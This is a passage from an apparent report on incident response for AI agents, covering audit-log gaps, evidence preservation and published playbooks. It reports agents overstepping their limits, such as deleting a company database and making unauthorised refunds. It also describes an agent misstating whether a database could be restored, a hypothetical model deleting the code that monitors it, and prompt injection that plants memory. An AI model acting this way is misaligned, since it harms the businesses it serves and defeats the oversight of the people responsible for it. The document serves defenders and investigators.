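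The comparison also uncovered a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. It sometimes rejected a model's reply, for example because it contained several tool calls, without recording the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so the missing records hid attempted actions but no damage.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. One AI model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human readers, judging in groups of three, detected 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so a company usually has to add one.

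An outside log still misses any traffic the agent sends to the model or its tools by another route, and a dishonest operator could rewrite the log. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for days.

### The procedure, in order

Suppose the finance team at the support desk notices that the payment company made 31 refunds on Monday, while the agent's log lists 30.

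1. Treat the log failure as an incident. The team names an owner and notes when it found the gap. It also checks whether the entry is really missing, because it may be late or hidden. For missing prompts in Microsoft's tools, Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, sends a harmless test prompt, then checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text and whether the investigator has permission to read it. The next step should not wait for the answer.

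2. Restrict high-risk actions. The team suspends the agent's power to make refunds, edit records and send email. It should also block access to confidential files, since in the Copilot case the unrecorded actions were reads. Staff can do the urgent work by hand and note it in a separate system.

3. Start a second record outside the agent's reach. The quickest way is often to switch on the history that the customer database or mail gateway can keep. A proxy that all the agent's traffic has to pass through covers more but takes longer to set up. Dai and colleagues gave the outside log its own database account and blocked every network route except the proxy. The agent's credentials must not allow it to edit or delete the new record.

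4. Save related logs before they expire. The team lists each log with its deletion date and exports the most urgent first. If sign-in records last 30 days and the first doubtful refund was 26 days ago, four days remain. Here the payment, email and sign-in records matter most.

5. Rebuild the timeline. The team compares the agent's log with the payment company's list in both directions, and matches refunds by identifier where it can, because clocks differ between systems. An entry without a refund does not prove that someone invented it. In Shaw's experiments, the log contained hundreds of approvals whose answers never reached the program that had asked.

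6. Mark the gap. A note gives its start and end, the kinds of event affected, how the team found it and which records fill part of it. Entries that the team reconstructs should carry the date of the reconstruction and their source. The team keeps them apart from the originals, because inserting them would break the hash chain and look like tampering.

7. State which conclusions the gap rules out. This belongs in the incident report and in anything that the company tells customers or a regulator.

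8. Test the logging, then lift the restrictions. The team performs one known action of each kind and looks for its entry, and repeats the test over the following weeks. In Copilot Studio, all four missing events appeared when Datadog retested them in October 2025. A month later, two of them had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

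### Which conclusions a gap rules out

Zhao works through an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires approval on a separate authorisation server before the agent sends any email with an attachment.

| Evidence about one email | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The mail gateway delivered it, and the server's complete log contains no approval | The agent broke the policy, even though its own log shows that someone clicked to confirm |
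| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway shows a fourth email where the agent's signed log lists three, and people may share the account | Undecidable, because a person may have sent it |

The first email alone disproves the firm's statement. To support it, the firm would need evidence about every email in the period and proof that there were no others. A gap therefore weakens a claim that something never happened more than a claim that it did.

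At the support desk, the payment company's list proves that the 31st refund took place, but not that the agent made it if staff use the same account. Nor does the list rule out other, unrecorded actions by the agent. A company can still rely on an old Copilot entry that names a file. But if it searches the log from before the fix and finds no entry for a salary file, it cannot conclude that nobody read the file through Copilot. An accurate report would say that the company found no record of access and that its records for the period may be incomplete.

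### Stopping or continuing when logging fails

A company can avoid some gaps by making an agent stop whenever it cannot write to the log. Shaw's November 2026 study measured the downsides of this approach. A checking service decided whether each tool call was allowed and saved the decision in a hash chain before replying. If it could not save the decision, it returned no decision. The calling program then either refused the tool call or carried it out and left a marker showing that no decision existed.

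Shaw tested the service under 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and a full disk. In 70 runs and about 156,000 requests with the safe database setting, every decision the service returned had exactly one record.

The main drawback was refused work. In five one-minute runs with a database crash, the role set to stop had 199 of its 2,183 calls (9%) refused. The role set to continue carried out all 1,888 of its calls, but 62 of them left only a marker.

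Writing the log entry before each reply also takes time, about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second if 99% of replies had to arrive within half a second. At 400 edits an hour, the support desk needs only one decision every nine seconds, well below that limit, but a company with thousands of agents might reach it. These measurements come from one laptop, and a slower database lowers the limit sharply.

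Confirming entries before saving them raised the rate only from 56 entries a second to 70 when a single program was writing to one chain. That small gain does not justify using the setting for an audit log, since it lost seven decisions.

Stopping is the better choice for refunds, deletions, emails to outsiders and access to confidential files, because a wrong action without a record is hard to find and harder to undo. An agent that searches public help pages can continue with a marker, and so can one whose delay would do harm, such as an agent that blocks stolen bank cards. Before it acts, the program should save the marker somewhere that does not depend on the failed log.

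Stopping also creates a security risk. In the full-disk test, the service refused every request once the remaining space ran out, so anyone who can fill the log's disk can halt the agent. A company that chooses to stop needs an alarm for low disk space and people who can take over. It should also check the default setting, because the product in Shaw's study keeps running and raises an alert unless the customer chooses otherwise.

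### The privacy case against logging everything

A complete log of an agent's work would contain customers' messages, employees' questions and parts of every file the agent opened. Anyone who stole the log would get all of this, and a manager could use it to monitor staff. Data-protection law also requires companies to limit the personal data they keep. Pirch and colleagues therefore want selective logging, with controls on who can read the logs. Microsoft leaves prompts out of its audit log for privacy and security reasons.

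If the log shows that Copilot opened a file while answering a question, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot hardly used it. Office 365 for IT Pros attributes this concern to the law firm Redgrave.

One response is to record less about each action. Zhao suggests keeping only the fields needed to settle a stated claim, and limiting access and storage time. But a log can also record too little. A draft internet standard for agent identity that Zhao examined requires the log to record the requested action, but does not require details such as an email's recipient. Without the recipient, an entry would be useless in most leak investigations.

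Another option is to keep the content but encrypt it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the main log holds only hashes and basic details, and each event's full content has its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. This works while the company cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it.

Neither reply removes the conflict, because an investigator looking for a prompt injection needs the text that the agent read. The support desk could keep the time, identity, tool, recipient and amount of each action for a year or more, and the encrypted ticket text for a few months. An injected ticket discovered after its text is deleted would be harder to investigate, and the company should knowingly accept that before an incident happens.

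### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or deploy such systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that only changes addresses probably is not.

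The technical standards were also unfinished when Zhao checked them in September 2026. The international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute or who should write them, so a company could comply with it and still have only the agent's own record of what it did.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a fault can go unnoticed. A year passed between Bargury's talk and Microsoft's fix, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would by then have had logs for only the second half of that year.

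## January 2025 to mid-2026: the first written playbooks

Between January 2025 and January 2026, four organisations published guidance on AI incidents. A company can adapt this guidance instead of writing all of its response procedures from scratch, but parts of it need correcting first.

The earliest playbook is the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It mainly covers how companies and government share information about an incident, so a responder needs another source for containment. Raunak and Cihon later adopted its definition of an attack on AI, which extends the usual definition of a security incident to AI systems and to other systems that they enable or create.

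### What the guides recommend

A panel of experts wrote the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) for OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The guide is meant for security staff who know little about AI, and has separate chapters for attacks on an AI system, on its supply chain and on an outside model provider.

If someone breaks into the provider of the support desk's model, OWASP recommends revoking or rotating the model's keys, limiting or suspending requests to the provider, and rechecking everything the model produced while it was compromised. The recheck is easy to forget. If the agent approved 300 refunds during that time, changing the keys won't reverse the ones it should have refused.

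The guide's three chapters on specific events all concern attacks, so a company whose chatbot gives customers false information would find no procedure for it. Yet one of the guide's opening examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer. The guide's lists also mix urgent steps with long projects. Under eradication, for example, OWASP includes retraining the model to resist attacks, which a company that rents its model can't do. A team should put the few actions it can take in the first hour on a separate page.

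CoSAI bases its containment steps on how the system works. If the model looks up documents, the team quarantines the data source. If it is an agent, the team disables its tools. For a simple chatbot, CoSAI suggests input checks, content filters and a lower temperature setting, which makes the model's answers more predictable. Lowering the temperature does not stop the model from following an injected instruction.

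CoSAI also assigns authority for taking a model offline. An incident commander is accountable, an engineer carries out the shutdown, and the company consults its lawyers. Consulting them could cause a delay at night, so the company should decide in advance which shutdowns don't require it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes how to judge a company's readiness rather than listing steps to follow. It rates a system on observability (how well staff can see what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can intervene). Staff with too little control may see an agent's wrong edits but be unable to block them, while those who can stop the agent but can't find the cause tend to shut down more than they need to.

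The institute therefore recommends stopping the smallest affected part. This keeps more of the business running, but only if the team knows which part is affected. The PocketOS deletion showed that an agent may have a route nobody expected. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first, with measures staff can reverse. That rule is safer in the first minutes, and the team can narrow the shutdown once it knows more.

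| | OWASP | CoSAI | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Checklists for three kinds of attack | General workflow and six sample playbooks | Concepts and invented scenarios |
| Containment | Restrict or isolate the model, in proportion to the effect on the business | Disable tools, quarantine data or reset memory, depending on the system | Stop only the affected part |
| Recovery | Roll back, retrain or replace the model, then test it | Restore service in phases, with closer monitoring | Switch to another model or version, or repair the affected part |

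OWASP also has a simple method for rating severity, which *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) recommends as one option. The team scores the incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in each of five categories: the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finances, and the effort of repair. The highest score becomes the overall rating. Suppose the support agent sends one customer's medical details to a stranger, and the scores are 1, 4, 1, 3 and 2. The incident rates 4, even though the service never went down. Averaging the scores would give 2.2 and make the incident look minor.

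### CoSAI's memory-injection playbook, step by step

One of CoSAI's sample playbooks covers MINJA, the attack that makes an agent write harmful records into its own memory. The support desk could use this playbook after a malicious ticket leads the agent to save the note about skipping a customer's identity check.

1. Monitor new memories. A program looks for records that drift in meaning, repeat each other or contain reasoning that connects a harmless request to a harmful action. The planted note might pass, because it looks like an ordinary exception. A complaint from staff or a wrong action should therefore also start the playbook.

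2. Decide whether the record is suspicious. If it isn't, the playbook ends. CoSAI describes the monitoring as continuous, so this is probably a mistake. Software that followed the sample literally would stop watching after the first harmless result. The "no" branch should lead back to the monitoring step.

3. Quarantine the agent's session. The team suspends access to the poisoned part of the memory and keeps the current session away from customers. This is a good first move, but other sessions may share the same memory, so the team should pause reading and writing for all of them.

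4. Alert the response team. The alert includes a snapshot of the memory, the activity logs and the queries that the attacker probably used.

5. Analyse the record. Staff compare it with earlier, harmless reasoning to confirm that someone planted it.

6. Remove the poison. Staff delete or relabel the harmful records, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. Relabelling is enough only if the software then keeps the record out of the agent's searches, which some memory systems do not do. The support desk doesn't need to retrain anything, because the note is in the memory store and not in the model.

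7. Log the incident. The playbook then ends.

These steps could get a team through the first hour. But the sample has no step for dating the first bad record, finding summaries that repeat it, or correcting the actions that followed, so a customer's parcel could still go to the attacker's address. It also has no test for whether the fault returns and no step for putting the quarantined agent back into service.

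### Whether the samples could run as written

CoSAI wrote its samples in the style of CACAO 2.0, an OASIS standard for playbooks that both people and software can follow. A company could, for example, have software lock an account and then wait for a person to approve the next step. This works only if the playbook uses terms that the software can interpret.

CoSAI lists eight types of playbook and eight types of step, but five of its six samples contain types that are missing from those lists:

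| | CoSAI's description of CACAO | Training-data sample | Other five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of playbook | Eight types, such as detection, mitigation and remediation | Detection | "incident-response", which is not on the list |
| Choice between paths | "if", "while" or "switch" | None | "decision", which is not on the list |
| Action | Runs commands, which can be manual | Runs a notebook, then asks a person to review the result | Describes the task but contains no commands |

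The five samples could not run as written. Software that accepted only the listed types would reject them, and more tolerant software would have no commands to run. The samples also name the link between steps differently from the training-data sample, so a program that can follow the steps in that sample might fail to follow them in these five.

The training-data sample is much closer to working. It uses only listed types, but the company still needs the notebook that checks the data. That notebook would also have to apply the anomaly threshold of 0.85, which the sample sets but no step refers to. The workflow has no branches, so it ends the same way whether or not the check finds poisoned data.

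The repairs are fairly simple. The five samples contain six "decision" steps. Five are yes-or-no questions and can become "if" steps. The sixth is a choice between three sources of an injection (a user, a retrieved document or the agent's configuration), so it needs "switch". An editor could also give each sample a listed type, such as mitigation, and turn each description into a manual command. Staff could then follow the playbook on screen, and the company could automate one step at a time. Until the samples are repaired, people can use them as flowcharts.

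### What the six samples cover

| Kind of incident | Closest CoSAI sample | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Stolen cloud credentials | Leaks through an AI system's answers or tools |
| Prompt injection | Injection through several channels; poisoned search tags | Listing the exposed data and replacing secrets |
| Poisoned memory | MINJA; AgentPoison | Tracing later actions and testing whether the fault returns |
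| Unsafe agent, no attacker | None | The whole procedure |
| Supply-chain compromise | Poisoned training data, in part | Packages, connected services and any response after detection |
| Deepfake | None | The whole procedure |
| Failed audit log | None | The whole procedure |

Two of these matches are loose. In the sample on search tags, an attacker changes product labels so that a recommendation system promotes or hides the products. The sample's response is to remove the item from the search index, have a person check it, and rebuild the index. The labels contain no commands for the model, but the same steps would also suit an injected document.

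The credentials sample is based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an attacker took the personal data of more than 106 million people. The breach didn't involve an AI system, but the sample is the only one of the six with a step for notifying regulators and customers, so a team could copy that step into the prompt-injection playbook.

The missing playbooks are within CoSAI's scope, because its list of incident types includes deepfakes and agents that take unexpected actions. But every sample response starts with signs of an attack. If the support desk relied on this library, it would have no playbook to follow after its own agent deleted the customer database.

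### Purging history without losing evidence

CoSAI advises teams to copy the evidence first, and also to reset the memory and purge the conversation history. A team can do both if it suspends the agent before doing either. But CoSAI's list of evidence includes the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and copying everything before containment could let the harm continue for more than an hour.

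Suppose the support desk ran its own model. The memory and conversations take up 2 gigabytes, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the team can copy 200 megabytes a second. Copying the memory and conversations takes 10 seconds, but copying the weights takes about 83 minutes. If the agent keeps overwriting 400 addresses an hour while the team copies the weights, it will damage about 550 more records.

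The team can copy the weights later, because clearing the memory does not change them. After suspending the agent, it needs to copy only the memory and conversations, and can purge them once it has checked that the copy opens. CoSAI's own memory playbook follows nearly the same order, which starts with quarantine, includes a snapshot in the alert and leaves deletion until later.

The two pieces of advice conflict only if a product can't suspend its memory or export it. In that case, the team can disconnect the whole assistant and ask the provider to save the records. If the provider can't save them, the team has to decide whether stopping the harm is worth losing the evidence.

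OWASP's order of steps carries a similar risk. Its supply-chain chapter lists removing the model's container (the package in which its software runs) as a containment step, but the instructions to preserve files and logs come later, under post-incident activity. Removing a container usually deletes anything stored only inside it, so it is safer to disconnect the container and copy its contents first.

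### Whether AI needs its own playbooks

Several organisations argue that ordinary incident response is not enough for AI. CoSAI writes that "a specialized AI Incident Response Framework is a necessity". OWASP says that "AI incidents require considerations that run beyond normal cybersecurity incidents". The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks "do not adequately address situations unique to AI", such as decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

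Meghnagi and colleagues, at the consultancy Deloitte in Italy, give the most practical version of this case. Ordinary procedures are designed for systems that behave consistently, have faults engineers can patch, and leave evidence in familiar places. An attack through a chatbot may involve no malware or stolen password, and the network may record it as a normal successful request. If investigators ask a commercial AI model to analyse a malicious prompt, its safety measures may make it refuse. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend arranging access to another model in advance, such as one the company can run in an isolated environment.

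Some of the same people also argue for extending ordinary practice. "There is no need to rebuild the AI incident response program from scratch," Meghnagi and colleagues write. Microsoft says that AI breaks the old way of tracing a fault to a line of code, but that "most of the fundamentals" of incident response still hold. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) describes the Japanese institute's approach as one that "extends existing incident response frameworks rather than replacing them". Nelson, who works on SP 800-61 at NIST, asked those who want changes to justify them: "What example incidents motivate new 800-61 guidance?"

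These organisations disagree less than the slogans suggest. None proposes abandoning the usual phases, and even those most attached to the phases accept that some steps must change. They have not settled which incidents need separate instructions.

A serious disadvantage of a separate AI programme is that nobody may open its playbook in time if a different team keeps it. The Japanese institute points out that teams often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and link it to AI only after analysis. Ownership could also become unclear. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application owner and the privacy or legal office.

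It makes more sense to keep one programme, with the same contact list, severity scale and incident commander, and add separate instructions where the existing ones would leave the harm in place. A company can find these gaps by imagining that its staff carry out the existing playbook perfectly and checking whether the harm would remain. For a stolen API key, the ordinary playbook would work if it included the agent's keys. For deepfake payment fraud, the company mostly needs its fraud procedure and a call to a known number. But a poisoned memory would survive a password change and a restart, so it needs its own playbook. An agent's wrong but authorised actions also need one, because there is no intruder to remove.

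In-Q-Tel (2026), the investment firm where Brennen works, says a containment plan for an AI system should, among other things, name the people involved and the person who decides. The plan should also explain how to reproduce the fault, when to watch an incident instead of interrupting it, and how to document who has handled the evidence. Most of these items would suit any incident. For the support desk, the AI-specific part might fit on one page per system, covering how to switch off each tool, where the memory is, and who can take over the work.

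### NIST's workshop and its two workstreams

In its AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to work with industry on including AI in incident-response standards and practices. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on the subject with companies, researchers and other responders. Its staff asked whether existing guidance was enough and whether AI incidents were really different from other incidents.

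There, Raunak and Cihon define their two categories of AI incident. In an attack on AI, an adversary compromises the AI system's security, for example through prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm in some other way. These incidents include deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon, and unintended failures, such as a model giving false answers or encouraging a user's delusions.

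NIST plans to begin with one workstream for each category:

- Updates to cybersecurity incident-response practices for attacks on AI.
- Recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety.

The division helps NIST assign the work to people with the right expertise, but it could leave gaps for ordinary companies. The deletion of PocketOS's database belongs in the second category because nobody attacked the agent, but a car-rental company's lost bookings don't threaten national security. If NIST keeps to that focus, a small business may find guidance on attacks and catastrophes but little on an agent that deletes its data.

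Deepfake fraud also fits poorly within the working definition of an attack on AI. Nelson pointed out that attackers can use AI to deceive people, which the definition doesn't cover, and asked what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. For a finance clerk who has just sent money to a fraudster, the right guidance is mostly the existing advice on payment fraud.

In August, NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which covers an earlier workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, a draft guide to managing the security risks of AI. NIST also has a report on a second workshop, held in January 2026, where participants discussed governance and how attackers can reach AI systems. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the profile calls for responders to analyse evidence such as model logs and to suspend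 the autonomy of a compromised AI system. That advice is useful, but neither report is the update to incident-response practice that NIST proposed in May.

### Whether a playbook improves the response

The evidence for these playbooks is mostly expert opinion. OWASP relied on its panel. CoSAI drew on published attacks and one older data breach, which show what can go wrong but not whether the recommended steps would have helped. The Japanese institute uses invented scenarios, which illustrate its approach but don't test it. In one, an AI agent orders an unauthorised shipment at night. A company without the right controls discovers the order too late, while a company with them blocks it automatically.

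In Saul's experience at Amazon Web Services, the teams that responded fastest to AI incidents had prepared better than other teams, but did not have more tools or people. Their preparation included managing the identities of their AI systems and setting up their records in advance. This is a reason to spend money on preparation before buying another product. But Saul gives no figures, and the well-prepared teams may also have had more skilled staff or simpler systems.

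The experiments on poisoned memory and on AIR, the system in which agents respond to their own incidents, measured individual repairs and automated rules. They did not test whether a written playbook helps a human team under pressure.

A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, can supply some of the missing evidence. OWASP recommends one every quarter for medium-sized companies, and CoSAI suggests the same frequency. Meghnagi and colleagues would start with a scenario in which an injected document makes an assistant leak data. Talking it through can reveal that nobody knows who may switch off the email tool, but it can't show how long switching it off takes, so CoSAI also recommends technical drills in which staff carry out the steps and time their responses.

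A company with enough staff could go further by forming five pairs of similar teams and giving one team in each pair the playbook. All ten teams would face the same simulated incident in a test copy of the support desk. The company would measure the time to the last harmful action, the share of affected records each team found, and whether the evidence survived. If the playbook made no difference, the teams using it would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of being faster in all five pairs. Speed alone should not decide the result, because a team can finish quickly by wiping the memory and failing to find the wrong addresses.

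## 2026: preserving evidence of what an agent did

CoSAI and OWASP tell response teams to save evidence, but an agent leaves traces in many places, and some traces last only seconds. Suppose the support desk's agent refunds €900 to a bank account that isn't in any customer's record. The company wants its money back and may later have to convince a bank, an insurer or a court of what happened.

### What to save first

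Forensic investigators normally start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. The table follows the paper's order and applies it to the support desk, which rents its model.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | What the support desk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | Often less than one request | Nothing, because the provider runs the chips |
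| Everything the model read for one request | Until the request ends, unless software logs it | Copy the log entry |
| Messages in transit to the model and tools | Moments | Save them if a recording was already running |
| The agent program's state in the server's memory | Until the program ends | Suspend the program and save the memory |
| Logs of requests and replies | Until their deletion date | Export them |
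| Documents the agent can search | Until someone changes them | Save a dated snapshot |
| Records of the agent's actions, and its persistent memory | Until the agent or a cleanup program changes them | Pause writing and copy them |
| The model itself | Long, for whoever holds it | Ask the provider to keep that version |
| Training data and its history | Longest | Ask the provider |

Actual deletion times can change this order. Persistent memory comes late in the list, but some memory systems merge records every minute, so copying that memory may be more urgent than exporting a log that lasts 30 days. Temporary files are also worth copying early because a restart can erase them.

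The team then records the exact model and system version, run settings such as temperature, and the errors each tool returned, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends. The paper also recommends recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the refund, that includes the order's payment status and the list of accounts the tool would accept.

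Outside services usually keep their records longer, but the team should still ask them on the first day to preserve what they have. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so the customer may hold the only full copy. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) notes that usage and billing records may then be the only evidence the provider has.

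### Hashes, clocks and custody

The team computes a hash of each file immediately after copying it, and stores the hash where the analysts cannot change it. The analysts work on a second copy. If the first copy still gives the same hash a year later, nobody has altered it. As with a hash chain, a matching hash does not show that the file was complete or accurate to begin with.

The team also needs to check the clocks. Suppose the agent's log puts the refund request at 10:03:10, but the payment company recorded the refund at 10:02:00. Someone else seems to have made the refund before the agent asked for it. The team then finds that the agent's server runs 90 seconds fast, which puts the request at 10:01:40, 20 seconds before the refund.

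Corrected time = recorded time − number of seconds the clock is fast

The request therefore went out at 10:01:40, which was 20 seconds before the refund. The team should write down each clock's error before anyone resets the clock, and leave the original times in the files.

Chain of custody is the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which examines programs for running models on one's own computer, calls for documenting every step from the first copy to the final analysis. An entry might record that Ana Ruiz exported the refund log at 10:25 UTC and gave a copy to an outside investigator at 11:10, along with the log's hash and storage location. US federal courts may also ask whether others can test the method and whether it has a known error rate. Simple copying tools are better suited to those tests than an AI system's summary of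 the files.

### The five groups of evidence in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. It takes instructions through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, control a browser and send email. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined what OpenClaw leaves on a disk.

They first read the source code to find where OpenClaw might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted, then checked the contents of those files against what they had asked the agent to do.

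| Group | What they recovered | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text the model produced before acting, and changes of model | The full reasoning, where the provider returns only a summary |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, credentials and dated backups of the settings | A reliable record of which tools the model could use at a given moment |
| Knowledge | Memory files, daily notes and a profile of the user | The exact text the model had before it, and edits made outside the agent |
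| Communication | Messages, sender details and attachments | A direct record of what the user saw, which investigators have to infer |
| Actions | Tool calls with their results, scheduled tasks and work given to sub-agents | Older runtime logs and some sub-agent records |

The richest source was the session transcript, which contains messages, reasoning and tool calls in one file. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators may still find it. In a sub-agent's transcript, a message labelled "user" may come from the main agent, so a responder could blame a person for an instruction the main agent wrote.

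Some evidence disappears quickly. OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs in a temporary folder outside its main one, and each time it starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. Restarting the agent after an incident can therefore destroy the log of what happened. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. By default, OpenClaw also removes a sub-agent's run from its list about 60 minutes after creating the entry, although the sub-agent's transcript often survives.

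Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of the agent on one operating system, and did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic. Other agents may leave less evidence: Gruber and Hilgert compared their five groups with an earlier study of AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, and found that its investigators had recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of actions. The five groups are a good checklist, but a company should run a few harmless tasks on its own agent to see which groups it can fill.

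### Why the same prompt may not repeat the event

Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave the same way every time, even when they held constant everything they could control. The same reminder request sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file that the agent checks periodically. An investigator who looked only for a scheduled task could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

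The paper gives three reasons why the agent's runs varied. The model selects its output partly at random, the software assembles a slightly different context as memory and files change, and outside services return different answers at different times. A provider may also have updated the model since the incident. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across the runs, so investigators can rely on finding them in the expected places.

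The company can prove the refund from saved records, without a replay. The saved tool call shows the amount and the account the agent submitted, and the payment company's reply shows that the refund went through. The saved input shows whether the account number came from a customer's ticket. The team can also send the same tool call to a test copy of the refund tool. If ordinary software decides which accounts are acceptable, the test copy should give the same answer every time under the same settings.

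Repeated runs are still useful for finding a cause. Anthropic tests explanations of a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring the effect of each edit over 30 responses. Suppose the support desk runs the saved request 30 times with the suspicious ticket and 30 times without it, and the wrong refund appears in 12 runs with the ticket and none without it. If the ticket made no difference, all 12 failures would occur in the runs with the ticket less than once in 10,000 such tests. This is strong evidence that the ticket can cause the fault, but weaker evidence that it did so in the original event, because the model or its context may have differed that day.

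If the fault never returns, the team should keep the original records and report that it could not reproduce the event, not that the event never happened.

### What happened, what caused it, and why the model chose it

An incident report should keep these three questions apart, because they need different evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | Possible finding about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Tool calls, results and outside records | The agent sent €900 to an unknown account |
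| What caused it? | Inputs, settings, permissions and repeated tests | A ticket supplied the account number, and the tool accepted any account |
| Why did the model choose it? | Reasoning text, and tests of rival explanations | The model treated the ticket as an authorised instruction, or confused two customers |

An incident usually has several causes. Ezell and colleagues separate faults in the system's design, conditions around it, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Here the unrestricted refund tool is a design fault, and the ticket is one of the surrounding conditions. Calling the agent's mistake an error of understanding describes its behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person. The company can correct the tool and remove the ticket without determining which kind of error the agent made.

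Records can also show that a document influenced an action without showing that it justified the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false memory that causes an action without justifying it. If the ticket only misled the agent, the incident report should not call it the "basis" for the refund.

Even the source an agent cites can be hard to identify. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, took 64 actions from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The software had prompted the agents to cite their inputs by short labels, such as "in-3". Two other AI models then read the records to identify which one each agent had cited.

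In 28 cases, this was impossible without a table that linked the labels to the records. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28 cases. Twenty-two of those answers were correct, but the evidence it had could not support them. With the table, it gave 24 supported answers and made four unsupported claims. A simple matching program gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table, and reported insufficient evidence when that was the right conclusion.

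A company should therefore save both the table and the records, and use a simple program to match them where possible. An AI system can help search a long log, but a person should check each finding against the record it names. Agreement between two AI systems is not enough, because the two models in the experiment sometimes made the same unsupported guess. A correctly matched label shows what the agent cited but doesn't explain why it acted.

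### When an agent's explanation helps

An agent's explanation after an incident is only a lead, because it can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about restoring the database. If the support agent says it misread an account number, the team should check its inputs for a similar number and give the explanation little weight if there isn't one.

Reasoning text from before the action is more useful. It may include a document name or a false assumption that the team can check, such as "the supervisor has approved this account". But it does not always reflect what shaped the model's answer, and many providers return only a summary. The team should save it with its timestamp and a note on whether it is the full text or a summary.

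*Model Incrimination* describes a sensible way to use such text. The researchers read it for possible explanations, then test these by changing the agent's environment. At the support desk, the team could remove the supposed approval from a test copy. If the agent still makes the refund just as often, the approval was probably not the reason.

Why an agent acted matters more when it seems to have worked against its own oversight. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, for example because it was trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive actions for approval may be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring could look for a way around the filter. *Why did my model do that* warns against treating even seemingly conclusive evidence as proof of intent, because models also make strange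 mistakes.

Most companies can't tell which explanation is correct during an incident, and they don't have to. Withdrawing the agent's refund permission at the payment company stops the refunds in either case, provided the agent has no other way to issue them.

### What full, partial and outside-only access allow

Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare three kinds of investigator in an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

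| Access | Evidence available | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: the model's provider | The model and its training data, as well as records of its use | Links the recommendations to poisoned training examples | High |
| Partial: the financial firm | Prompts, logs, searchable documents and tool calls | A suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
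| Outside only: a regulator | Outputs, times and the reported model version | The harmful pattern is real, but its cause is unclear | Low |

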